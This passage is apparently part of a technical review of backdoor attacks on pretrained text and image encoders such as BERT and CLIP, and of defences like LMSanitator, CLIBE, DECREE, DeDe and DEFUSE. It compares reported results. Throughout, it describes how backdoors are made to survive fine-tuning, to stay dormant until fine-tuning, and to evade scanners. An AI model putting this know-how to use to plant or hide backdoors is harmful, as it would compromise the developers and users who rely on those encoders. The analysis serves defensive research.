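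Wei and colleagues mention an earlier attack that used logical combinations of words, but they didn't test LMSanitator on it. They note that such attacks rely on the user not changing the weights much. Cheng and colleagues' results with SOS, which they also list under combination triggers, are consistent with this. They planted SOS using film reviews and then fine-tuned the model for other tasks. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on a second set of film reviews, but only 9.2% on AG News and 0.9% on offensive language. SOS is tied to a label, though, and a combination tied to a target vector might carry over better to other tasks.

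### Defences that don't search for the trigger

#### CLIBE: changing the weights

Zeng and colleagues search among the model's weights, so they don't have to describe a dynamic trigger. They reason that a backdoor relies on neurons that stay dormant on clean text, and that a suitable change to the weights can activate these neurons without any trigger.

CLIBE starts with reference texts that a finished classifier assigns to some label a. It adjusts the weights in the attention layers until the classifier gives a few of these texts another label b. It then runs the altered classifier on the remaining reference texts and calculates how far the score for b exceeds the score for a:

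$$D(x)=z_b(x;\theta+\delta)-z_a(x;\theta+\delta)$$

Here θ is the original weights, δ is the change, and z is the classifier's score for a label. If the change has activated a backdoor, it should push nearly all texts towards b by a similar amount. The values of D then lie close together, so their entropy is low. In a clean classifier, the change should carry over less well to texts that weren't used to find it. CLIBE reports a backdoor if the entropy falls below a threshold.

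Zeng and colleagues tested CLIBE on syntactic triggers, stylistic triggers, and triggers that use a machine-written continuation of the text. Across four tasks and two types of Transformer, the average F1 score was above 0.90, and the average AUC (the probability that a backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a clean one) was above 0.95. They also scanned 49 popular models from Hugging Face and found one that probably contained a dynamic backdoor. They report that none of three adaptive attacks evaded CLIBE effectively. One attack targeted the entropy, and the other two targeted the way CLIBE changes the weights.

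CLIBE needs a finished classifier, because a bare encoder has no labels. It also needs reference texts related to the task, although texts written by ChatGPT worked too. It searches once for each ordered pair of labels, so it runs two searches for a spam filter and 182 for a classifier with 14 labels.

A developer could build a classifier on a suspicious encoder and scan the classifier. They wouldn't have to guess the attacker's task, because a task-agnostic trigger produces some label in any classifier. But Zeng and colleagues consider an attacker who fine-tunes the model for a task and chooses the label, so their method's success may not carry over to a classifier built this way. PICCOLO, another method for backdoors tied to a label, failed on Wei and colleagues' POR encoders.

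#### Token substitution: changing the text

In *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) check incoming texts for triggers while the classifier runs. For example, a film-review classifier might label "When the credits rolled, the audience cheered" as positive. Their program keeps words such as "when" and "the", the punctuation and any rare words, since these may belong to a trigger. It replaces the other words with ones the classifier associates with negative reviews. A clean sentence should then be labeled negative, but a triggered one should stay positive because its structure hasn't changed. If the classifier still gives the original label with a probability above 90% in more than eight of ten attempts, the program treats the text as triggered.

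The table shows the share of triggered texts that the method caught on BERT-base, with the attack's success rate in brackets. The BITE attack adds words associated with the attacker's label in the training data.

| Trigger | SST-2 (film reviews) | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sentence structures | 94–99% (97–100%) | 88–100% (99–100%) | 95–99% (98–100%) |
| Style | 47% (66%) | 78% (86%) | 87% (92%) |
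| BITE | 14% (83%) | 58% (91%) | 7% (9%) |

The method works well on sentence structures, where ONION caught no more than 25% of the texts. It's less reliable on styles, though its figure on film reviews is low partly because the attack often failed. It does worst against BITE, especially on film reviews, where the attack usually succeeded and the method caught only one text in seven. Li and colleagues explain that BITE's triggers vary from text to text, so replacing words can destroy the trigger along with the meaning. A combination of ordinary nouns would probably escape detection for the same reason.

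Li and colleagues used equal numbers of clean and triggered sentences, so the precision they report is higher than it would be in practice. Their figures imply that the method wrongly flagged about 7% to 14% of clean film-review sentences and 2% to 7% of clean news sentences. Where triggered sentences are rare, most of the sentences it flags would therefore be clean.

The results also show that a sentence structure can survive rewriting. Cheng and colleagues suggest that users rewrite incoming texts to weaken SynGhost. Li and colleagues tested a simple version of this defense by translating each text into French and back. On BERT-base, it caught at most 27% of texts with syntactic triggers.

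Token substitution needs a finished classifier even more than CLIBE does, because it uses the classifier's scores both to choose the replacement words and to judge the result. It therefore can't be used to reject an encoder before use. It may still protect a system built on a SynGhost encoder, since Li and colleagues tested it against four of SynGhost's five structures. But each classifier in their tests had one structure tied to one label, whereas a SynGhost encoder reacts to five structures, and replacing the content words might move a text from one cluster to another.

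## What if the backdoor sits in particular layers or stays inactive until fine-tuning?

An attacker can also choose which layers hold the backdoor, or build one that stays inactive until a developer fine-tunes the encoder. The choice of layers mainly affects how long a backdoor lasts. An inactive backdoor is a bigger problem for LMSanitator, DECREE and Patronus, because they look for abnormal outputs from the encoder as published.

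### What fine-tuning changes

BERT-base consists of a table of word embeddings, twelve layers that run in sequence, and a head that the developer adds on top. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce the head's errors on labelled texts. The upper layers adapt to the task, while the layers near the input respond to more general features of language and change much less. A word's embedding changes only if the word occurs in the fine-tuning texts, so a rare trigger word usually keeps the embedding the attacker gave it.

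Suppose fine-tuning changes the weights of layer l by Δ_l. If the changes are small, the new output for a triggered text is roughly

$$f(x\oplus t;\,\theta+\Delta)\;\approx\;f(x\oplus t;\,\theta)+\sum_{l}J_l(x\oplus t)\,\Delta_l$$

where J_l measures how strongly the output depends on the weights of layer l. The backdoor survives if the sum is small. It also survives if the sum moves all the triggered outputs together to a place where the head still gives them one label.

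Backdoors tend to fade during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues put a POR backdoor in RoBERTa-base and built news classifiers with training sets of different sizes. The attack succeeded less often as the training set grew when they used fine-tuning, but its success rate stayed high when they used prompt-tuning.

Factors other than the amount of data also matter. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored BERT encoders on ten tasks and measured how often triggered texts received the attacker's label. The table shows five of the tasks, and the "clean encoder" column gives the rate without a backdoor.

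| Task | Training texts | Clean encoder | NeuBA | POR, staircase | POR, corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingspam (spam) | 2,603 | 4.1% | 40.9% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 22,500 | 9.3% | 11.2% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 60,614 | 8.0% | 75.9% | 100% | 99.6% |
| AG News (topics) | 108,000 | 5.6% | 34.8% | 78.0% | 91.4% |
| Yelp (restaurant reviews) | 585,000 | 12.1% | 23.8% | 80.1% | 95.4% |

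POR still worked after fine-tuning on more than half a million restaurant reviews, while NeuBA had almost no effect after fine-tuning on 22,500 film reviews. A developer therefore can't rely on a large training set to remove a backdoor.

### Layerwise poisoning

The idea of choosing which layers to backdoor comes from attacks that tie a trigger to a label. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) planted backdoors that succeeded up to 100% of the time after fine-tuning, even without access to the developer's data or settings. But they found that a higher learning rate, which makes fine-tuning take larger steps, could remove a backdoor.

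In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) explain that earlier attacks calculated their training error only at the top of the network, so they mostly changed the upper layers, which fine-tuning then changes again. Their layerwise method trains every layer to react to the trigger, including those that fine-tuning hardly changes.

The paper calls these backdoors "deeper", meaning that they sit in the first layers, next to the input. The term is a bit confusing because "deep" layers are usually the ones far from the input.

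The method needs labelled texts from the developer's task or a similar one, such as one collection of film reviews in place of another, so it isn't task-agnostic. Li, Song and colleagues say it could also work with unlabelled text, but they didn't test this.

They measured the label flip rate, the share of triggered texts from other classes that the fine-tuned classifier puts in the attacker's class. They compared their method with ordinary poisoning (BadNet) and with RIPPLe, which is Kurita, Michel and Neubig's method with one component removed. The table shows the results for single-token triggers.

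| Developer's task | Attacker's data | Clean encoder | BadNet | RIPPLe | Layerwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 8.9% | 12.0% | 18.0% | 56.5% |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 8.9% | 14.4% | 16.0% | 51.0% |
| IMDB | IMDB | 8.6% | 17.7% | 24.5% | 44.0% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 8.6% | 11.0% | 11.5% | 15.0% |
| Lingspam | Lingspam | 0.7% | 82.1% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| Lingspam | Enron | 0.7% | 44.2% | 36.2% | 79.2% |
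| Enron | Enron | 0.4% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 48.4% |
| Enron | Lingspam | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.4% |

The layerwise method was clearly better in five of the eight comparisons. It made little difference in the other three, and on Enron it failed when the attacker had only Lingspam data. It also had trouble with long texts. In the fourth row, using ten triggers per review instead of one raised the rate from 15.0% to 55.7%.

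The film-review results come from fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.0001, well above the 0.00002 to 0.00005 that is normal for BERT. At the lower end of the normal range, all three attacks worked on SST-2. BadNet and RIPPLe began to weaken at the upper end, and their success rates fell below 50% at 0.00007. So the layerwise method is mainly useful against a developer who raises the learning rate to remove backdoors.

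Making the backdoor this durable lowers the model's accuracy on film reviews. When the attacker used the developer's own dataset, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 89.5% on SST-2 and from 93.5% to 88.6% on IMDB. On the spam tasks, the F1 score fell by at most 0.6 points.

Fine-tuning weakens even the layerwise backdoor. When the researchers tested each layer of a fine-tuned model, the trigger still had a strong effect in the first layers but a weaker one in the top few.

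### Does a durable backdoor also escape scanners?

Li, Song and colleagues poison the first layers so that the backdoor survives fine-tuning, and they use combinations of tokens as triggers to escape a search for single words. Descriptions of this attack sometimes mix up these two purposes. According to the survey *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (2025), for example, layerwise poisoning improves resilience against both defences and forgetting, and also makes detection harder.

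Their detection test supports the distinction. They inserted each word from the SST-2 reviews into other reviews and measured how often it changed the label. This revealed a single-token trigger but missed token combinations, a difference unrelated to the choice of layers. They didn't test any scanner that inspects a whole encoder.

LMSanitator and Patronus test the encoder's final output. If a trigger still gives many texts nearly the same abnormal vector, their tests don't depend on which layer causes this. The backdoor's location could affect how easily a trigger search converges, since the gradients pass through all the layers, but nobody seems to have measured that.

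The layerwise backdoor itself might be hard for LMSanitator to find, for a different reason. Its training only requires triggered texts to land on the attacker's side of a boundary between labels, which they can do without all landing on one point. A label-based backdoor in the upper layers would have the same advantage.

Poisoning the first layers may even make the backdoor easier to detect for a scanner that examines individual layers. Li, Song and colleagues replaced the trigger in a text with a harmless rare token and measured how far each layer's vectors moved. In the first layers, the CLS vector barely changed in a model fine-tuned from clean BERT or in one poisoned with RIPPLe, but it changed noticeably in the layerwise model, a difference that a scanner checking only the final output would miss.

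An auditor could also compare weights without running the suspicious model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes doing this with the suspicious model's weights, those of its base model, and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that base. The paper studies fine-tuned language models rather than encoders, but a similar comparison could help detect layerwise poisoning. Ordinary fine-tuning hardly changes the first layers, so large changes there would look suspicious. However, the auditor would need the original encoder, and there isn't one if the attacker trained a new encoder from scratch.

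### When the target vectors move

Fine-tuning also causes a problem for LMSanitator if the encoder has an ordinary, active backdoor. Zhao and colleagues object that the target vectors drift. They are right about the check on incoming texts, because the stored list of vectors goes out of date.

This doesn't affect the verdict on the encoder before use, and Wei and colleagues designed LMSanitator's check for frozen encoders. The criticism therefore limits where a developer can use the check, but it isn't evidence that LMSanitator fails at its intended job.

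Triggered outputs can also move without spreading out. Zhao and colleagues found that in a BERT classifier for film reviews, texts with a POR trigger formed a separate cluster and all received the attacker's label. Searching again after fine-tuning might well find that cluster in its new position.

Patronus avoids the drift by searching for the trigger word, but it identifies the word by its effect on the encoder, so it too works only if the backdoor is active during the scan.

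### Backdoors that fine-tuning activates

Researchers call a backdoor "dormant" when it can't yet produce a wrong label, or when the encoder's outputs are also still normal. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which presents an attack on image encoders, lists NeuBA among the backdoors that stay dormant until fine-tuning. NeuBA is dormant only in the first sense. It can't produce a wrong label until the encoder has a head, but its outputs are abnormal from the start, which is why LMSanitator can find its target vectors. Backdoors that are dormant in the second sense are much harder for a scanner to detect.

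*Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this harder kind on CLIP's image encoder. The attacker simulates how a developer is likely to fine-tune the encoder and prepares the weights so that the expected changes activate the backdoor. In the formula above, the first term, f(x ⊕ t; θ), looks normal, and the abnormal part is in the sum, which is zero until the weights change. LMSanitator, DECREE and Patronus vary the input and keep the weights fixed, so they test only the first term.

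The attacker doesn't need the developer's data. In the stricter of two tests, Li, Wang and colleagues prepared the encoder with ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and then fine-tuned it on other collections. The table shows how often pictures with the trigger received the attacker's label and how accurate the model was on normal pictures after fine-tuning.

| Collection | Success before fine-tuning | Success after fine-tuning | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, backdoored encoder |
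|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 0.13% | 99.16% | 96.26% | 95.64% |
| Flowers102 | 0.11% | 99.19% | 90.63% | 88.86% |
| Food101 | 0.61% | 99.63% | 84.88% | 85.23% |
| OxfordPets | 0.12% | 99.58% | 92.36% | 92.03% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.24% | 99.67% | 75.56% | 76.71% |

The attacker pays very little for this. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in the worst case and rose on two collections.

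These results used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. On Caltech101, the attack also succeeded 96.5% of the time after fine-tuning all the weights and 94.1% of the time after prompt-tuning. The prompt-tuning result is worrying for LMSanitator, which relies on a frozen encoder behaving in use as it did during the scan. Added prompts can apparently activate the backdoor even though the original weights stay the same.

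The developer in these tests had only 16 pictures per class, so we don't know whether the backdoor would survive fine-tuning on a large dataset. The attacker's target was always the first class in the developer's dataset, and it isn't clear how an attacker who knows nothing about the task would choose that class. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that the encoder represents a common concept such as "dog" similarly across datasets, but that helps only if the developer's task includes the concept.

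#### The seven defences

Li, Wang and colleagues ran seven defences on their encoder, and none flagged it. All seven flagged the older attacks BadNets and Blended, and three flagged BadCLIP, an attack designed for models like CLIP.

Only four of the seven defences scan a model: Neural Cleanse, GangSweep and two versions of a method called TND. STRIP checks incoming inputs, while CBD and CleanCLIP are training methods meant to prevent or remove backdoors. CleanCLIP fine-tunes the model, which should activate this backdoor, so it's unclear what passing that test means. The paper gives a single pass or fail for each defence, without false positive rates or the number of encoders tested.

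The tests didn't include DECREE, LMSanitator or Patronus. DECREE would probably fail too. Before fine-tuning, pictures with the trigger stayed close to normal pictures of the same class, so the collapse that DECREE looks for was absent. The trigger is also a faint pattern that can cover the whole picture, whereas DECREE looks for a small patch. LMSanitator and Patronus work on text, and neither *Dormant Backdoor* nor *Poison-then-Hide* attacks a text encoder, so neither paper measures how these defenses would do against a dormant backdoor in BERT. They would probably miss it, because the effect they look for wouldn't be present until fine-tuning.

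### Scanning again after fine-tuning

The obvious defense is to scan the encoder again after fine-tuning, because the backdoor must be active by then to be useful to the attacker. *Dormant Backdoor* plots the fine-tuned model's label scores, and the triggered pictures form one tight cluster away from their original classes. This closely resembles the representation collapse that scanners search for.

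Nobody seems to have published a test that scans the encoder again after fine-tuning. Li, Wang and colleagues say they used seven defences to examine both the attack's initial stealth and its persistence after fine-tuning. But they report only one result per defence and explain it by saying that the backdoor is inactive before fine-tuning, so we can't tell from their results whether a second scan would detect it.

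In Wei and colleagues' main test of LMSanitator, the clean models had been fine-tuned, so the 6% false positive rate is roughly what to expect from a second scan after fine-tuning. There is still no evidence on how many backdoored encoders LMSanitator would detect at that stage.

Patronus may need new thresholds for a second scan. Fine-tuning an encoder moves texts with the same label closer together, so a strongly negative word such as "dreadful" could pull many film reviews towards one cluster even if the encoder has no backdoor. With the current thresholds, Patronus might wrongly flag such a word as a trigger.

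A second scan also has to cover whatever the developer added. If the developer used prompt-tuning or LoRA, the original encoder file is unchanged, and scanning it again would give the same clean result. The scanner has to run the encoder with the trained prompts or matrices in place, so each task needs its own scan, whereas one scan used to serve them all. But the developer now has a finished classifier and can also use scanners that need one, such as CLIBE.

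A buyer could also fine-tune a copy of the encoder on a public dataset and scan the copy before starting on the real task. If 16 pictures per class from any of five collections can activate the backdoor, a short trial run would probably activate it too. An informed attacker might respond with a backdoor that needs longer or more unusual fine-tuning, but it would then stay inactive for many of the developers the attacker hoped to reach.

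Some users can avoid the problem by checking where the file came from. Kurita, Michel and Neubig recommend verifying that pretrained weights are genuine, as people already do with other software. This check catches a copy of CLIP that was altered to carry a dormant backdoor, because its weights differ from OpenAI's even if its outputs look the same. It can't help if the original publisher is the attacker.

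## What have attacks on image encoders shown?

The dormant backdoor in CLIP is one of several attacks that researchers have built for image encoders but not yet for text encoders. Scanner designers and informed attackers have also responded to each other more often in work on image encoders. DECREE's designers published an adaptive test in 2023, other attacks then got past DECREE, and later defences used those attacks as test cases. For text encoders, most of the evidence on adaptive attacks comes from the people who built the scanners.

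The results matter for text because DECREE, like LMSanitator and Patronus, looks for representation collapse, which Feng and colleagues describe as a "dense area" among the encoder's vectors. But the attackers in this section usually choose the target class beforehand, which gives them an advantage over attackers who use NeuBA or POR. Their success rates count only pictures that receive the intended label.

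### Loosening the cluster

Feng and colleagues evaded DECREE the same way Wei and colleagues evaded LMSanitator, by penalising similarity between the outputs for triggered inputs. They trained ten encoders at each penalty strength and used them to build classifiers for STL-10, a collection of photographs with ten classes. DECREE flags an encoder if the patch it finds has a relative size below 0.1. The table gives the averages.

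| Penalty | Accuracy on clean pictures | Attack success rate | Relative size of the patch found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 99.7% | 0.056 |
| Weak | 73.0% | 93.6% | 0.084 |
| Medium | 72.5% | 69.9% | 0.140 |
| Strong | 72.1% | 31.0% | 0.276 |

They conclude that it's quite difficult to evade DECREE and keep a high success rate. That conclusion depends on what happens between the weak and the medium penalty, a range they didn't test. The patch size passes 0.1 a little over a quarter of the way between those two rows. If success falls at the same pace, an encoder that only just escapes would still succeed about 87% of the time. This estimate assumes a straight line between two averages, so the true figure could be quite different, but even the measured 69.9% is a good result for an attacker. By comparison, POR models with scattered outputs escaped LMSanitator 29 times out of 30 but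 produced the intended label only 18% of the time.

The averages also don't show how many of the ten encoders passed the scan at each penalty strength. At the weak penalty the average is already close to the threshold, so one or two may have passed, and an attacker who scans privately needs only one that passes.

The penalty lowers accuracy by three to four points, about the same loss as with the scattered POR backdoors. Nearly all of that loss appears at the weakest setting, so an attacker who accepts it can raise the penalty with little further loss.

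Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.15 would catch the medium attack, but it would probably also flag more clean encoders. At 0.1, DECREE had two false positives in the main test, both among the 30 clean encoders with the same architecture and training data as the ones in this table.

### Staying within the normal spread

*Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) went further with DRUPE, an attack that keeps the vectors of triggered pictures within the distribution of clean ones. Five of the paper's six authors had also worked on DECREE. In *DeDe*, Hou, Li and Yao (2024) report that DRUPE bypasses DECREE, which detected BadEncoder in their tests. They don't give the size of the patch that DECREE found.

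To match a distribution, an attacker has to match its spread as well as its position. Evading DECREE depends on the spread, because DECREE requires only an average similarity above 0.99 and doesn't check where a cluster lies. If DRUPE had moved a tight cluster in among the clean vectors, DECREE could still have found it.

The disguise seems to do little harm to attack success or classifier accuracy. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured success rates between 96.1% and 98.4% for DRUPE across six combinations of encoder and task. Accuracy fell by at most 2.4 points in four of the six and rose in the other two. Hou and colleagues found a bigger loss on CIFAR10, where a classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with a DRUPE encoder and 90.7% with a clean one. But accuracy was only 86.4% with BadEncoder, which doesn't disguise its vectors,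 so most of that loss comes from the backdoor itself. DRUPE's trigger is still a patch that a person looking at the picture could notice.

A similar idea worked much less well in text. When Wei and colleagues moved POR's outputs towards the clean ones, all the models escaped LMSanitator only once the attack's success rate had fallen to 9%. The attacker's knowledge of the target class probably explains a lot of the difference. If the target is "truck", DRUPE can spread the triggered pictures over the whole region where the encoder puts trucks, and a classifier will label any vector in that region "truck". A task-agnostic attacker has no such region, because the boundaries between labels don't exist yet.

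### Doing without the patch

DECREE also assumes a small patch that is the same on every picture. Making the patch larger doesn't help the attacker. Feng and colleagues tried a patch covering 19.1% of the picture, and DECREE found a substitute with a relative size of 0.049. They explain that the encoder learns to react to only part of the patch. Colour had a greater effect. The substitute's relative size was 0.037 for a white patch, 0.081 for a purple one and 0.082 for a green one, so DECREE only narrowly detected the coloured patches. They didn't test a coloured patch together with the similarity penalty.

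Feng and colleagues also tested two triggers that do not use a patch, both taken from attacks on ordinary classifiers. WaNet slightly warps the whole picture, and Invisible (also known as ISSBA) adds a faint pattern that differs from picture to picture. Neither worked on an encoder. Classifiers built on the encoders gave the attacker's label to 10.2% of pictures with the WaNet trigger and 10.0% with the Invisible trigger, about what chance would produce with ten classes, compared with 99.7% for the patch. Feng and colleagues concluded that such attacks can hardly succeed on encoders trained without labels.

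Three newer attacks gave a mixed picture:

- CorruptEncoder uses a patch, and DECREE detected it with a patch size of about 0.08.
- SSLBackdoor escaped with a size of about 0.23, but its success rate was below 10%, so it was hardly a threat.
- CTRL, whose trigger extends over the whole picture, also escaped at about 0.23.

CTRL evades scanning but is less reliable as an attack. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it succeeded 62% to 85% of the time when the developer's task used the same set of images as the encoder's training. It averaged only 29% across the six combinations where the sets differed.

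#### INACTIVE

Zhang and colleagues also looked into why the borrowed triggers fail. Many image encoders learn by comparing altered copies of the same picture, for example one in greyscale and one with shifted colours, and the training rewards the encoder for giving both copies the same vector. Suppose an encoder F has learned this perfectly for a whole set of alterations. If the trigger T belongs to that set, then

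$$F(T(x))=F(A(x))\quad\text{for every picture }x\text{ and every alteration }A$$

and the triggered picture has the same vector as any other copy. The paper presents this as a proof that nobody can plant a backdoor with such a trigger. That's a bit strong, since an attacker who changes the weights can also make the encoder less than perfect. But it does explain the difficulty. To react to the trigger, the encoder has to unlearn something that its training taught it to ignore.

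Their own attack, INACTIVE, makes a faint change that differs from these alterations. (The name is an abbreviation, but the backdoor is active from the start.) The change covers the whole picture and varies between pictures, so it violates two of DECREE's assumptions. The table shows the results for encoders trained on CIFAR10 or STL-10.

| Encoder's training pictures | Developer's task | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, backdoored encoder | Attack success rate | Relative size of the patch found |
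|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | STL-10 | 76.1% | 74.0% | 99.7% | 0.25 |
| CIFAR10 | Traffic signs | 81.8% | 79.2% | 98.7% | 0.15 |
| CIFAR10 | House numbers | 61.5% | 63.7% | 98.8% | 0.39 |
| STL-10 | CIFAR10 | 86.8% | 87.1% | 99.6% | 0.21 |
| STL-10 | Traffic signs | 76.1% | 75.8% | 98.0% | 0.20 |
| STL-10 | House numbers | 55.4% | 58.6% | 99.8% | 0.34 |

DECREE judged all six encoders clean. INACTIVE's average success rate was still 99.1%, and it lowered accuracy by at most 2.7 points. When Feng and colleagues evaded detection by loosening the cluster of triggered images' embeddings, the attack's success rate dropped by 30 points. INACTIVE changes the trigger instead, so it doesn't need to loosen the cluster.

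It is less clear from the paper whether the cluster is intact. Zhang and colleagues offer two reasons why DECREE fails: the trigger isn't a patch, and the attack narrows the gap between triggered and normal pictures inside the encoder. Their measurements don't support the second reason well. During training, the triggered vectors moved away from the clean ones and towards those of the attacker's target pictures. However, Beatrix, a run-time filter that looks for unusual vectors, caught 499 of 500 triggered pictures when the attack was BadEncoder and none of 500 when it was INACTIVE. I think the triggered pictures still gather in one region, but that region looks ordinary by Beatrix's measure. If so, a scanner might find the backdoor by searching among faint changes to the whole picture instead of patches.

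INACTIVE has practical limitations that the table doesn't show. The attacker needs to know which alterations the encoder's training used, and has to process every picture digitally. Because the change is calculated separately for each photograph, it can't be printed and stuck on a road sign as a patch can. But people have trouble seeing it. In a test of human inspection, participants misjudged 49.5% of the pictures, about what guessing would give, compared with 6.4% for the patch.

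### From scanning encoders to checking pictures

If an attacker can disguise both the cluster and the trigger, a scanner that searches for them in advance has little evidence to find. Several later defences instead look for triggered pictures while the encoder is in use. A backdoor does harm only when the encoder receives a triggered picture, and the resulting vector then doesn't match the picture. For example, the picture may show a cat while the vector describes an aeroplane.

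A buyer can't use this kind of check to decide whether to reject an encoder, because it detects nothing until somebody attacks. But it could help against dormant backdoors if the developer sets it up after fine-tuning.

#### DeDe: rebuilding the picture

Hou and colleagues train a decoder, a network that turns the suspicious encoder's vectors back into pictures. A vector contains too little detail for this, so the decoder also sees a few small pieces of the original. For a picture x, DeDe measures the reconstruction error

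$$\ell(x)=\big\|\,x-h\big(f(x),\,M\odot x\big)\big\|^2$$

where f is the encoder, h the decoder, and M a mask that hides 90% of the picture during training and 99% during the check. If f(x) describes an aeroplane and the visible pieces come from a cat, the decoder produces something that resembles neither very well, and the error is large.

The developer needs no labels and no knowledge of the trigger. The developer can train the decoder on any large collection of pictures, even if a few carry the trigger. With 50,000 pictures, this took 71 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

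DRUPE's disguise doesn't help it against DeDe, because a cat's vector hidden among those of aeroplanes looks normal but is still the wrong vector for that picture. DeDe told triggered pictures from clean ones with an AUC of 0.997 for DRUPE and 0.981 for BadEncoder. After DeDe filtered the pictures, DRUPE succeeded 2.1% of the time, while BadCLIP, which attacks CLIP with an adversarially optimised trigger, still succeeded 30.5% of the time.

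The error rates are less impressive when attacks are rare. When 1% of the pictures had the DRUPE trigger, DeDe caught 98.5% of those pictures and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the clean ones, so about three of every four flagged pictures were clean. For BadCLIP, more than nine of every ten flagged pictures were clean.

The researchers also seem to have given DeDe some help. For CTRL, they hid less of each picture during training and added noise images to cover the unusual region where CTRL puts its vectors. A developer who didn't know the attack would have no reason to do this. In the main test, where half the pictures had a trigger, the detection and false positive rates add up to almost exactly 100% for every attack. That would happen if DeDe flagged the more suspicious half of the pictures, and a developer wouldn't know that half was the right share. The AUC doesn't depend on how many pictures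 DeDe flags.

Hou and colleagues don't report an adaptive test.

#### DEFUSE: comparing the meaning

Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *DEFUSE*, object that exact reconstruction is the wrong goal. Two photographs of the same kind of dog can differ in almost every pixel. DEFUSE therefore adapts a public image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, so that it draws a new picture from the suspicious encoder's vector. A trusted encoder φ then compares the new picture with the original:

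$$s(x)=\cos\big(\varphi(x),\,\varphi(G(f(x)))\big)$$

G is the adapted generator, and φ is DINOv2, a public image encoder. A low score means that the two pictures show different things.

The table compares DeDe's original results with a rerun in the DEFUSE paper. The original results use AUC, and the rerun uses AUPRC, which summarises what share of flagged pictures are triggered as the detector flags more pictures. A perfect detector scores 1 on both, and the weakest ones here score about 0.5.

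| Attack | DeDe, original test (AUC) | DeDe, rerun (AUPRC) | DEFUSE (AUPRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| DRUPE | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| CTRL | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| CLIP Backdoor | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| BadCLIP | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

Chen and colleagues attribute DeDe's poor results to their larger pictures, which were 224 pixels on each side. They say the original paper used 64. Picture size can't be the whole explanation, because Hou and colleagues also used 224-pixel pictures for the two attacks on CLIP, and DeDe detected CLIP Backdoor perfectly. The papers used different targets and triggers, so DeDe may be sensitive to those as well.

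DEFUSE did best on all five attacks, but DRUPE was the hardest for it to detect. It caught 80.2% of DRUPE's triggered pictures, and 84.7% of the pictures it flagged were triggered. DBCL, another detector in the same test, came close, with an AUPRC of 0.79 against DEFUSE's 0.81. The two papers' results for DRUPE differ, since it was among the easiest attacks for DeDe to detect in the original test.

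The check takes a lot of computation. DEFUSE has to generate a picture for every input, which takes at least 20 steps for the best results, whereas DECREE scans an encoder once in under half a minute. The developer also needs a large collection of pictures to adapt the generator, and has to adapt it again for each encoder.

The DEFUSE paper reports two adaptive tests. In the first, the attacker knew the whole system and added a small, calculated disturbance to each triggered picture so that its reconstruction looked more like the original. On 50 pictures, this reduced the AUC to 0.78. Adding random noise to the incoming pictures raised it to 0.90, but the attacker didn't know about the noise. One who did could allow for it when calculating the disturbance.

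In the second test, the attacker added triggered pictures to the data the developer used to adapt the generator. Even 30,000 of them, about 3.3% of the total, made little difference. Chen and colleagues suspect that the generator's earlier training limits what it can learn from so few examples.

Neither test changes the encoder, which is the part the attacker controls best. An informed attacker could train the encoder to give triggered pictures a vector that a classifier assigns to the target class but the generator still treats as the original picture. These two goals conflict because both programs learn from the same clean vectors, but they conflict only partly, since a classifier for ten classes uses only a small part of the information in a vector. We don't know how often such an attack would still succeed.

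#### The Platonic Defense: asking other encoders

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by the same first author, drops reconstruction. It relies on the observation that large encoders tend to represent the same pictures as similar, even if they were built in different ways. Untrained networks with the same architectures show almost no such agreement, so it must come from training. If the similarities a suspicious encoder assigns to a picture differ from those of several trusted encoders, the picture may contain a trigger.

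The developer passes each picture through the suspicious encoder and through trusted ones such as DINOv2 and CLIP. A small network learns to give low "energy" to sets of vectors from the same picture and high energy to sets in which the suspicious encoder's vector comes from another picture. Training it takes clean pictures but no labels or triggered examples. A second version of the network can also repair a suspicious vector by moving it towards one consistent with the trusted encoders' vectors.

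Unlike the other defences here, this one comes with a theoretical guarantee. For an ideal energy function, the average gap between mismatched and matched sets is at least as large as the mutual information between the suspicious encoder and the trusted ones, meaning how much their vectors reveal about each other. For a trained network with an average gap γ, the paper derives

$$\mathrm{AUC}\;\ge\;1-2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{8\kappa^2}\right)$$

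where κ describes how widely the energies vary around their averages. This needs a careful reading. If all the energies lie in a fixed interval, the paper sets κ to half its width. The gap can't be wider than the interval, so γ is at most 2κ, and the right-hand side never gets above −0.21. That guarantees nothing. The formula promises more than guesswork only if the gap is at least 3.3 times κ, and a developer would have to establish that by measurement.

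The guarantee also covers only vectors from randomly chosen other pictures, while an attacker chooses the vector deliberately. A trigger that makes the encoder represent a cat as a lynx creates a smaller mismatch than one that makes it represent the cat as an aeroplane, so a comparison with the trusted encoders might miss it.

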